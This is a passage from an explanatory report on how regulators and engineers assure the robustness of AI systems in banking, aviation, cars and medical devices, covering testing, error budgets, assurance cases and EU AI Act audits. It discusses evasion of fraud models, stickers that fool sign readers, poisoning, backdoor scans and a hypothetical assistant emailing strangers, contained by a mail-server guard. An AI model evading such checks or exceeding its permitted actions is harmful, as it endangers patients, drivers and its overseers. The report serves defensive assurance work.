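The guideline calls for a cybersecurity risk assessment before release but mostly leaves the details on manipulation to OSFI's technology and resilience guidelines. It does require traceable training data, which helps a bank investigate poisoning, and reviewers may examine the data and software libraries used in third-party models.

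The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines specifically for AI on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they take effect in two stages. The requirements for oversight and risk management come first, in October 2027. The controls over a model's life cycle, which matter most to a tester, follow in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

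MAS has been more explicit about attacks than its American and Canadian counterparts. Its December 2024 review of how financial institutions manage the risks of AI models covered stress tests and simulated attacks, and noted that third-party AI needs extra testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*. Under the final guidelines, a bank remains accountable for AI that others develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 proposal, says MAS also expected contract protections and contingency planning for such AI. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

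### Which duties reach the model?

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Manipulating the model | Changing platform or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | Covered only through general device security | No specific duty |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, non-binding | Tests aim mainly at the surrounding software | More documents if security may change |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft | Names evasion, poisoning and theft | Results for different equipment |
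| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Covered only through state-of-the-art security | Tests must address every listed configuration |
| DORA | Binding | Possible in a penetration test, but not required | Tested exit plans |
| SR 26-2 | Final, not enforceable | Not mentioned | No specific provision |
| Canada's E-23 | From May 2027 | Left mainly to other guidelines | Review after component changes |
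| Singapore's AI guidelines | From October 2027 and October 2028 | Simulated attacks in the 2024 review | Contingency planning in the proposal |

The binding rules in force today mostly protect the IT systems around a model. Regulators have generally named attacks on the model itself only in drafts, recommendations or rules that don't apply yet. The model risk rules do cover the model, but their methods were designed for honest mistakes and changing markets.

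How much this matters depends on how an attacker would reach the model. To alter a patient's X-ray, an intruder normally has to get into the hospital's network or the scanner first, so ordinary security prevents many attacks on the classifier. A fraudster needs only a bank account to send payments, see which ones the bank blocks and adjust the next attempt. The fraudster can keep probing the fraud model this way even if the bank has excellent network security and passes a penetration test.

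The fraud model is therefore more exposed than the X-ray classifier, yet no binding rule in the table specifically requires the bank to measure how easily a customer can evade it. The bank can set that requirement in its own validation policy. Before each release, testers with ordinary accounts and a fixed number of payments would try to get known fraud patterns scored below the cut-off, and the bank would decide beforehand how many may succeed. The bank should check whether the supplier's contract forbids such tests before signing it.

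## Requirements for aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft design before it enters service, and they examine how engineers developed the software as well as how it performs. The main software standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires engineers to specify what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements and trace every piece of code back to one of them. They must also test each requirement and check that the tests have run all the code. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't include. The amount of evidence depends on the software's assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level C for major effects and level D for minor ones.

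### Why a trained network does not fit

Suppose a helicopter's software must warn the pilot when the helicopter is too heavy. In ordinary code, an auditor can find the line that compares the weight with the limit. But if a neural network estimates the weight, no single parameter in the network corresponds to a requirement.

Measuring how much of the code the tests have run also becomes nearly meaningless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree.

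When existing rules don't suit a design, an authority can impose a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that design. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* uses this approach because the current specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its answer learning assurance. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. Engineers draw the process as a W, which is two V-shaped development cycles side by side. The first produces a trained model and the second puts it on the aircraft:

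1. **Define the task.** State what the model must do, how serious a failure would be, and the conditions in which it will operate, such as ranges of speed and altitude.
2. **Manage the data.** Record where the data came from, and check that they are correct, complete and representative. Keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. **Train and verify the model.** Choose the performance measures, test on independent data, and estimate how much worse the model could do on new data (objective LM-04). Test small disturbances and abnormal conditions too.
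4. **Describe the trained model.** Specify every operation and connection, independently of the training software (IMP-04).
5. **Build it for the aircraft.** The code that runs the network is ordinary software, so DO-178C applies to it (IMP-05).
6. **Check that the model's properties have survived** on the aircraft's hardware (IMP-06).
7. **Verify the whole system** against its original requirements, and monitor it in service.

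If the developer later changes the chip or compiler, the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically, and the developer has to work out which of these steps to repeat.

The objectives come from a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024, and EASA doesn't present them as definitive guidance. Applicants can use them to see what the agency is likely to expect, and EASA can apply them to individual projects through special conditions. For now, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA accepts machine learning only at level C or below, and only for models that learned from labelled examples and stay fixed in flight.

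### Checking that properties survive the move

A developer could carry out the sixth step by repeating every test on the aircraft's computer or by reproducing the training software's calculations exactly, but both are expensive. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes an error budget instead.

Let e be the trained model's average error, and let ε be the largest difference between its outputs and those of the deployed model. For any input, the deployed model's error can't exceed the trained model's error plus ε. Its average error is therefore at most e + ε, and the deployed model meets a limit R if

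e + ε ≤ R

The researchers applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. On the network's own scale, its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which left a budget of 0.017. They calculated a budget for each of eight performance measures. The tightest was 0.008, so they used that one. The first result below comes from an aircraft processor and the others from an Intel server:

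| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within the budget of 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (bfloat16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The verdicts differed between the two 16-bit floating-point formats because FP16 keeps 11 significant bits and bfloat16 keeps only 8. A supplier who states only that a model runs "in 16 bits" hasn't given enough information.

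An error budget reduces the work in the second round of testing, because the engineer needs only the trained model's outputs, not the helicopters' true weights. But the researchers measured the largest difference on 4,288 test samples, and other inputs could produce a larger one. They question whether EASA's objective IMP-08, which confines this check to the test set, is sufficient. Limits on average error also permit large individual errors. In the same test, the trained network's worst error was 0.55, about ten times its average.

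### A worked example: estimating a helicopter's weight

A helicopter has no sensor that weighs it in flight, so crews add up the weights of the empty aircraft, people, fuel and cargo, and use a cautious total. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show when parts need replacing. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) took a newer network for this task through the second half of the W-shaped development process, assuming design assurance level C.

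The network reads 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments over about 12 seconds around take-off. It is a small recurrent network, meaning that it works through the moments in order and carries information from one to the next. The researchers set requirements first and then checked them:

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
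| Share of the variation in weight explained | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error on new data, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Effect of the smallest possible change in the inputs | Below 0.001 on the network's scale | Met in FP32 and 16-bit integers |
| Numbers inside the network | Always within their specified ranges | Proved |
| Same output as the trained model | Identical in every bit | 8 of 9 set-ups |

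For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 6 tonnes, an average error of 1.9% is 114 kg.

The researchers proved the fifth property with interval bounds, the simplest of the verification methods described earlier. The original design contained functions whose outputs had no upper limit, so no bound would have held. The researchers replaced them with functions that clip their outputs to between 0 and 1. This made the property provable and the network faster, but it also changed the network's calculations, so a network altered this way may need further training to regain its accuracy.

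The nine set-ups combined two aircraft processors with different compilers, settings and number formats. The one that failed used a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates x × y + z and rounds once instead of twice. For example, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61 at three significant digits. Subtracting 5.61 then gives 0, whereas the fused instruction subtracts before rounding and gives −0.0012. This is more accurate, but it isn't what the trained model calculated. A stricter compiler setting turned the instruction off, and the outputs matched again.

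Because the outputs were identical, the researchers could apply the accuracy results from the training computer to the aircraft's computer without measuring accuracy again. However, they compared outputs only on the test set of 2,110 samples. If those were a random sample of flights, agreement on all of them would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.14% of similar inputs give a different output.

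The researchers calculated that the accuracy result required at least 1,811 independent samples, so 2,110 was enough unless many of the take-offs came from the same helicopter.

In this study, "robustness" means only that every calculation stays within its permitted range. The researchers didn't test what happens if someone falsifies a sensor reading. They also left out a second model, meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because the future industry standard doesn't yet cover the way that model learns. They describe their results as a good starting point for certification, and no authority has approved the estimator on the basis of this study.

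### Where the aviation rules stand

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are jointly writing the industry standard, which is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It uses the same W-shaped process and covers only levels C and D. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A guide with use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow by mid-2027.

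EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 the agency proposed general specifications for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. The comment period closed in August.

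Since 27 July 2026, new aviation rules on AI safety components have had to take into account the requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union extended this duty to more parts of aviation law on the same date. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so EASA can adapt the requirements to aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of general rules. An applicant describes its model and proposes how to show that it is safe, and the applicant and the FAA record their agreement in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, used this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, Collins could treat the network as level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its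 training process. The FAA approved the method for showing compliance.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to take measurements including the deployed model's expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how well the data cover the permitted inputs. There is a good case for asking for evidence about both the process and the model, since only a test on the target hardware will show a rounding difference, while records of the training data may help trace a backdoor that tests miss.

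### Deliberate interference with an aircraft

Aviation already has a security process for connected aircraft. European rules for large aeroplanes require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions", and the standard ED-202A (DO-326A in the United States) describes how to assess them. The applicant identifies the ways into each system, works out which attacks could endanger the aircraft, adds protection and tests it.

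For the weight estimator, the assessment would have to cover attackers who send false sensor readings over the aircraft's network or replace the file containing the model's weights. Valot and colleagues keep this file separate from the program so that engineers can retrain the model without changing the code. Each time the aircraft's computer starts, it compares a checksum, a short number calculated from the file, with a stored value. This detects accidental damage, but someone who can replace the file might be able to replace the stored value too, so an applicant would also need a cryptographic signature.

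Guidance on attacks specific to machine learning is less developed. EASA's concept paper has separate security objectives for machine learning, and EASA (2026) advises other authorities to ask how an applicant will detect cyber threats and misuse after deployment. EASA's plan for its new rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the existing aviation rules on information security among those affected. EUROCAE's report on the security of AI systems is also a draft.

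The established definition of an electronic interaction includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks. This exclusion matters for systems that rely on cameras, such as one EASA examined that uses images of the runway to guide landings. Someone could try to mislead it by painting a pattern on the ground, without touching the aircraft's electronics. A security assessment that keeps to the definition could leave out such an attack, and a safety assessment might also miss it by considering only worn or snow-covered markings. Road vehicles are more exposed to this problem because far more people can reach a road sign than a runway.

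### How the road vehicle rules divide the work

Carmakers deal with several documents, each for a different cause of harm:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults, such as a broken camera or a software bug | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data, design and testing | Voluntary |
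| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering, from design to disposal | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity | Binding in the EU and other countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Approval of software updates | Binding in the EU and other countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026 |

ISO 21448 covers hazards such as a camera mistaking a low sun for a traffic light. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer reduces the risk in known hazardous situations and then searches for unknown ones, for example by driving in unfamiliar places. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to components that learn from data. It requires an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the AI component is safe enough, but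 doesn't set an error rate.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what needs protection, describe possible attacks, rate how harmful and how easy each one would be, and decide how to treat the risk. UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of process compulsory. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management, for up to three years, and then approves each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle, test the protection and watch for attacks on cars in use. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new cars since July 2024.

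UN Regulation 156 works the same way for software updates. The manufacturer must protect them against tampering, track which software each vehicle runs, and check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved.

### The latest UN rules on automated driving

UN Regulation 185 covers systems that perform the entire driving task, including those with no driver ready to take over. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A new UN regulation takes effect only after countries have had six months to object.

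The manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Its main evidence is an assurance case for safety (a "safety case") and an audited safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the work told the forum that the rules rely more on this evidence and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

The forum adopted a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can write into their own law. It requires tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that vehicles must record safety-relevant data, which would help investigators learn what a car detected before a crash.

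Simulation lets a manufacturer test thousands of altered road signs cheaply, but the results are useful only if the simulated camera responds to the signs as the real one does. Draft UN guidance on the new rules includes a way to judge whether a simulation is credible, but adds no obligations.

### One altered stop sign

Suppose someone puts a printed sticker on a stop sign, and an automated car fails to recognise the sign and drives into the junction. The standards would deal with this as follows.

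ISO 26262 doesn't help when a car misreads a road sign, because nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 seems a better fit, since the car's design can't cope with something in its surroundings. It clearly covers a sign that is faded or partly hidden by a branch. However, it excludes cybersecurity threats, so a safety team could conclude that a sticker designed to fool the car is the security team's responsibility.

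The security team could disagree, because UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a stop sign is neither electrical nor electronic. Most of the threats it lists concern servers, communications, updates and stored data. The list does include interference with sensors, so an authority could argue that a misleading sign interferes with the camera. The manufacturer could reply that the camera recorded the sign accurately.

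ISO/SAE 21434 allows engineers to assess the risk that someone will put a sticker on a road sign to mislead a car's vision system. The attack would rate high for both feasibility and impact, because a sticker is cheap and a crash can kill. But an engineer who starts from a diagram of the car's electronic connections may never think of it, because the sign isn't in the diagram.

ISO/PAS 8800 could make attacks on a classifier the safety team's responsibility again, because it requires developers to consider how an AI component can go wrong. A classifier that a small pattern can mislead has a weakness, whoever put the pattern there. Regulation 185 goes further by requiring a safety case for the whole driving task, so an assessor can ask how the car would handle a junction if it missed the sign. But the regulation doesn't cover cars that only read signs to assist the driver.

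If the manufacturer retrains the network to resist the sticker, Regulation 156 governs the update and ensures that the genuine new version reaches the car. The manufacturer still has to show that the new version doesn't miss other signs.

Assigning altered signs to the safety team wouldn't be enough, because safety engineers often rely on how frequently a situation occurs. Suppose 100,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, and accidental damage makes a car miss 1 sign in 100,000. The fleet misses ten signs a day. If an attacker finds a pattern that always works and puts it on a stop sign that 200 of these cars pass every day, the fleet misses 200 more. Most published patterns failed on the commercial cars described earlier, but an attacker would choose one that works.

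The two teams therefore need a joint entry in their risk files, with a named owner. The security team can supply patterns designed to fool this car, and the safety team can test how the whole car responds to them. The car might still stop because a map shows the junction or because it detects crossing traffic. The pass mark should depend on the car's behaviour and not on who altered the sign, which the car cannot detect.

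### European approval and American self-certification

In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of vehicle. An organisation designated by the authority, called a technical service, examines the documents and carries out or witnesses tests. If the approval is granted under a UN regulation, other countries that apply that regulation accept it.

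In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve designs beforehand, but it can buy and test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls.

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles only against the federal standards, and none of these includes a test of how well a sign-reading network resists manipulation. NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. The Global Technical Regulation could change this, but it would bind American manufacturers only if the United States adopted it. Even then, there might be no numerical pass mark, because the draft prescribes no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

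| Regime | Evidence of robustness it demands | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Tests on independent data and under disturbance, and proof that the model's properties survive on the aircraft | Measures, limits and methods, subject to EASA's agreement |
| FAA issue papers | Error, sensitivity and data coverage of the deployed model | Proposing a method that the FAA will accept |
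| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Audited processes, a risk assessment, tests of the protection and control of updates | Whether altered signs count as a threat, and the pass mark |
| UN Regulation 185 | A safety case, test results and monitoring in service | Much of the choice of scenarios and numerical targets |
| US federal vehicle rules | Nothing specific to AI before sale | Almost everything, with the risk of a recall or lawsuit |

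European approval lets an outside assessor question the evidence before anyone is hurt. How useful this is depends on the assessor's skill, because under Regulation 185 the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses much of its content. An assessor who doesn't ask about altered road signs could approve a car that no one has tested against them.

The American system gets new designs onto the road faster, and a recall can force a manufacturer to correct a weakness that an approval authority would have missed. But NHTSA first has to learn of the weakness. A car that runs a stop sign because of a sticker on the sign may leave little evidence of the cause if someone removes the sticker before investigators arrive.

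## Auditing the evidence and keeping approval after changes

The X-ray company may now have test results, certificates and a platform comparison, but none of these alone shows that a hospital can rely on the product. An assurance case uses them as evidence in a structured argument that the product has a required property in a stated setting.

### From evidence to an argument

The company's main claim is that version 2.3 is robust enough to sort this hospital's X-ray queue. That depends on several smaller claims:

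- On unaltered X-rays, both platforms meet the minimum standards.
- Moving from the graphics processor to the scanner's chip removes fewer than 1% of flags.
- The listed attacks remove fewer than 5%.
- An intruder can't get a replaced image past the signature check.
- Radiologists read unflagged X-rays soon enough to limit the harm from a lost flag.

Tests support the first three, and mathematical certificates can strengthen the third for small pixel changes. The fourth needs an ordinary security test and the fifth needs the hospital's own records. For each claim, the company writes down why the evidence supports it and what could still be wrong. The second might look like this:

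| Part | Entry in the assurance case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The platform change removes fewer than 1% of flags |
| Evidence | The scanner's chip kept all 299 flags in the final test |
| Reasoning | If it removed 1% or more, a clean run of 299 would happen less than 5% of the time |
| Assumption | The 299 archived X-rays resemble those that staff will take with the scanner |
| Doubt | Most of the archived patients were standing, but staff use the scanner mainly for patients in bed |
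| Response | Repeat the test on X-rays of patients in bed, or limit the claim to standing patients |

An auditor should spend the most time on the assumptions and doubts. The company wants its case to succeed and will tend to look for supporting evidence, so someone else has to ask how the claim could be false even if all the evidence is genuine.

Uncertainty also adds up across an argument. If three claims each have 95% confidence, the procedure guarantees only 85% confidence that all three are true. Dividing the permitted error among the three claims, as for several versions earlier, would raise the number of clean trials needed in the platform test from 299 to 408.

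### Why testing can't establish very high confidence

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a hundred uses. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the usual requirement for critical computer systems as less than one failure in a billion demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure, as calculated earlier, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

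Engineers of conventional software gain confidence from understanding the design as well as from testing. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure a program has no fault, and the only alternative is a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, they can be over 99% sure the program has no fault. But if the fault would cause only one failure in a million runs, they are still only about 90% sure after the same tests, because a faulty program would almost certainly have passed too. Their confidence about rare faults has to come from knowing how the program works.

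Nobody can justify that initial 90% for a typical neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand a network well enough, because training shapes its behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. Verifiers can prove some properties of small networks, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative.

They recommend trusting the model less and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by established methods. The mail-server rule for the hospital's assistant is one such system. If the assistant tried to email a stranger in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the rule independently failed to block one in a million attempts, a forbidden message would get out once in a billion tasks.

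A guard is harder to build when it has to perceive the world. A program that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles must first detect them, which usually takes another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that designers also need to improve the AI itself, and suggest using different systems to check one another. Similarly, no simple program can detect that the X-ray classifier has missed a pneumothorax, so the radiologist is the guard. The assurance case has to include evidence that radiologists still read unflagged X-rays carefully once they are used to the software.

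### What an audit should include

In a study published in October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues set out what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. These range from defining the claim and checking the data to keeping logs and stating who selected and paid the auditor. The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree".

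The high figure is weak evidence that the requirements work. About 81% of the respondents had at most three years' experience assessing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment. Some requirements are also easy to agree with, such as that data should be accurate or that reports should state their limits. Even the least popular requirement, on deciding which stakeholders to involve most, got 72% agreement, so the ratings hardly help an auditor with little time choose what to do first. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

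The written comments are more useful. One respondent warned against burdening low-risk systems, and another against confusing auditing with engineering. For example, an auditor should ask how a system performed before and after adversarial training, rather than accept the training itself as proof of robustness.

Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected outside suppliers. The researchers went back to the 74 papers, found support for the point and added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. Under it, the auditor must identify the external models, data, software and services that a system depends on, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state how restricted access to them limits what the auditor can conclude. For example, the faults in Anthropic's service in 2025 could make a customer's product worse without any change to the customer's code.

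### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor who can only send inputs can measure accuracy and attack the system as a customer might. If the attacks fail, the auditor can report only which attacks were tried, when, and with how many queries. The provider could also give the auditor's account better service than ordinary customers get.

An auditor who has the file containing the model's weights can run gradient searches, verifiers and backdoor detectors, and compare the model's behaviour across platforms on hardware they choose. The results apply to that file. To extend them to the product, the auditor has to confirm that the product loads the same file, then test the image preparation, filters and other software around it.

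Development records can reveal problems that no test of the finished product would show. For example, a company that tests many versions is more likely to get a lucky pass, and only the test history shows how many it tried. Records also show who supplied the training data and which tools converted the model. They may be incomplete or wrong, so the auditor should pick some reported results and reproduce them from the stored files.

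An auditor of the hospital's letter-reading assistant may have all the hospital's logs but none from the company that hosts the language model. Owotogbe and colleagues want the terms of access agreed before the audit, including how long access lasts and how any restriction limits what the auditor can conclude. The auditor could then report confidently on the mail-server rule but say that the evidence about the model covers only its behaviour during the test.

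### Who assesses under the EU AI Act

The Act often leaves the assessment to the provider:

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| University admissions software and most other Annex III systems | The provider |
| Biometric system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications and chooses to assess the system itself |
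| The X-ray classifier | A notified body, as part of the medical-device assessment |
| Biometric system built on the provider's own general-purpose model | The Commission's AI Office, through a notified body, if the system needs outside assessment |

For most sensitive uses, no outsider has to see the evidence before sale. An authority can demand it later, and Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that self-assessment also lacks the continuing outside surveillance of quality management that a notified body provides.

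They also found a gap in the rules for products. Medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even some in its higher risk classes. Without that assessment, the AI in them doesn't count as high-risk under the Act.

#### What a notified body can demand

A notified body starts with the provider's documents. Under the Act, as quoted in Blue Note Logic's list of obligations, it may require more evidence or tests, and must run tests itself, as appropriate, if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can also get access to the trained model on a reasoned request, but only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The body may therefore approve a system without running a gradient search on it. The X-ray company can make that less likely by offering the weights from the start.

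The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so it has some scope to look for a lenient one. The Act partly guards against this by requiring a provider that applies under the Act's own procedure to declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The 2026 amendments changed what product assessors must examine. Previously, some product laws let them inspect a product without auditing the company's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, unless the assessor also examines how the company handles changes. They also objected to the Commission's proposed amendment because, in some cases, it would have allowed an audit of the company without any test of the system. The European Parliament and Council met both objections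 in the final text by requiring an audit and surveillance of quality management and keeping the assessor's powers to demand or run tests.

#### The transition and the designation codes

Notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act, but those that already assess products such as medical devices may start without one. The authority that supervises them must first check their independence and AI expertise, among other things. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028.

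The law leaves some doubt about how long the temporary power lasts. The introduction to the amending law describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end before the requirements for medical devices begin to apply in August 2028. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying for designation. The X-ray company should therefore ask its notified body when it expects to be designated, not just whether it has applied.

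Each designation lists codes for the systems that the body may assess. Codes beginning with AIP refer to product laws, AIB to biometric systems and AIH to the underlying technology. The X-ray company needs a body with AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. AIH 0301 covers generative systems, and AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both, so its provider should look for a body with both codes. No code refers to attack testing or portability, so a provider has to ask separately about a body's experience with them.

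### What a certificate covers

Auditing how a company works, for a management system certificate, takes different skills from assessing a particular product. Jacobs and colleagues explain that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of management systems and doesn't by itself make a body competent to assess technical systems. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, services and processes. A buyer can check which standard the certificate's issuer is accredited under.

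ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, is an example of the first kind. An auditor checks whether the company has procedures for identifying and treating risks and whether it follows them. Buscemi and colleagues describe the standard's requirements as process-oriented and note that it specifies no procedures for verifying compliance with the AI Act. The X-ray company could be certified to this standard with careful records of a weak attack test.

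The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, certifies the security of products. A laboratory examines and attacks the product to check the security claims that the manufacturer lists in a document called the security target. If the scanner's security target covers only signed updates and protected storage, the certificate doesn't show whether altered X-rays can fool the classifier. The buyer therefore has to read the security target as well as the certificate.

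Under the AI Act, a notified body assesses both the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, so its assessment is the closest of the three to what a buyer would want. Its value as evidence of robustness still depends on the tests in that documentation, most of which the provider will normally have run.

A simple way to examine any scheme is to sort its criteria into controls and tests, as Buscemi and colleagues do for the AI Act. Two of their seven checks for technical robustness, backup components and the ability to hand over to a person, are controls. The other five are tests, including stress tests, deliberately caused faults and attacks. None of the seven compares the system's behaviour on different platforms, so a company could complete them all without noticing that its scanner loses flags.

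### Monitoring after approval

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a plan for monitoring them after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend stating what the provider monitors, how often, and which result triggers a new assessment.

Complaints would be a slow way to find a fault in the X-ray classifier. If it correctly flags 450 pneumothoraces a year, 90% of all cases, it already misses about 50. A driver update that removed 4% of those flags would raise the number missed to about 68 a year, and staff could take many months to notice.

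The hospital could find the same fault overnight by regularly running a fixed set of 300 X-rays through the scanner. The approved version flags all of them, so the fault would show up as about 12 missing flags. This check can't reveal a dirty detector or a new kind of patient, because the images never change, so the hospital also has to compare radiologists' findings with the classifier's flags on current patients. Logs should record the model version and settings for each result, or nobody will be able to reconstruct what went wrong.

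#### Incidents and near misses

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone has died. The AI Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Makers of medical devices report most harm to patients under medical-device law instead. If an attacker removes a flag but a radiologist still finds the pneumothorax in time, the attack may not count as a serious incident under the Act. The company should ask hospitals to report such near misses, since they may be the first sign that an attack works outside the laboratory.

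#### New attacks on an unchanged product

A new attack can make old evidence out of date even if the product hasn't changed. In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, for example, a model that resisted one attacker well did badly against a better-trained one. The Act's rule on repeating a conformity assessment concerns modifications to the system, so a newly published attack doesn't trigger it. The provider still has to manage the new risk, but the certificate can remain valid. Owotogbe and colleagues include newly discovered attacks among the reasons for a new assessment, and a buyer can write the same condition into the contract.

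### Which tests a change reopens

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider often can't know whether a new chip affects compliance until it has compared the platforms, so it should do this before deciding that the change is minor. Where the provider assesses its own system, no outsider checks that decision in advance.

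A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that plans to adapt someone else's model should check for such a statement first.

The assurance case helps limit the cost of each change, because it shows which claims depend on which parts of the system. The engineer finds every claim that relies on the changed part and repeats the tests behind it:

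| Change | Tests to reopen | Evidence that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights or new training data | Accuracy, attack tests, mathematical certificates, platform comparison, data checks and backdoor scans | Tests of unchanged guards, such as the signature check |
| New chip, compiler, driver or number format | Platform comparison, attack tests and certificates on the new platform, backdoor scan of the converted file | Records of where the training data came from |
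| New cut-off score | Accuracy, lost flags and attack tests | Comparison of the scores themselves across platforms |
| Different hosted language model | Task performance, attack tests, filters and the supplier's evidence | Tests of limits that ordinary software enforces |
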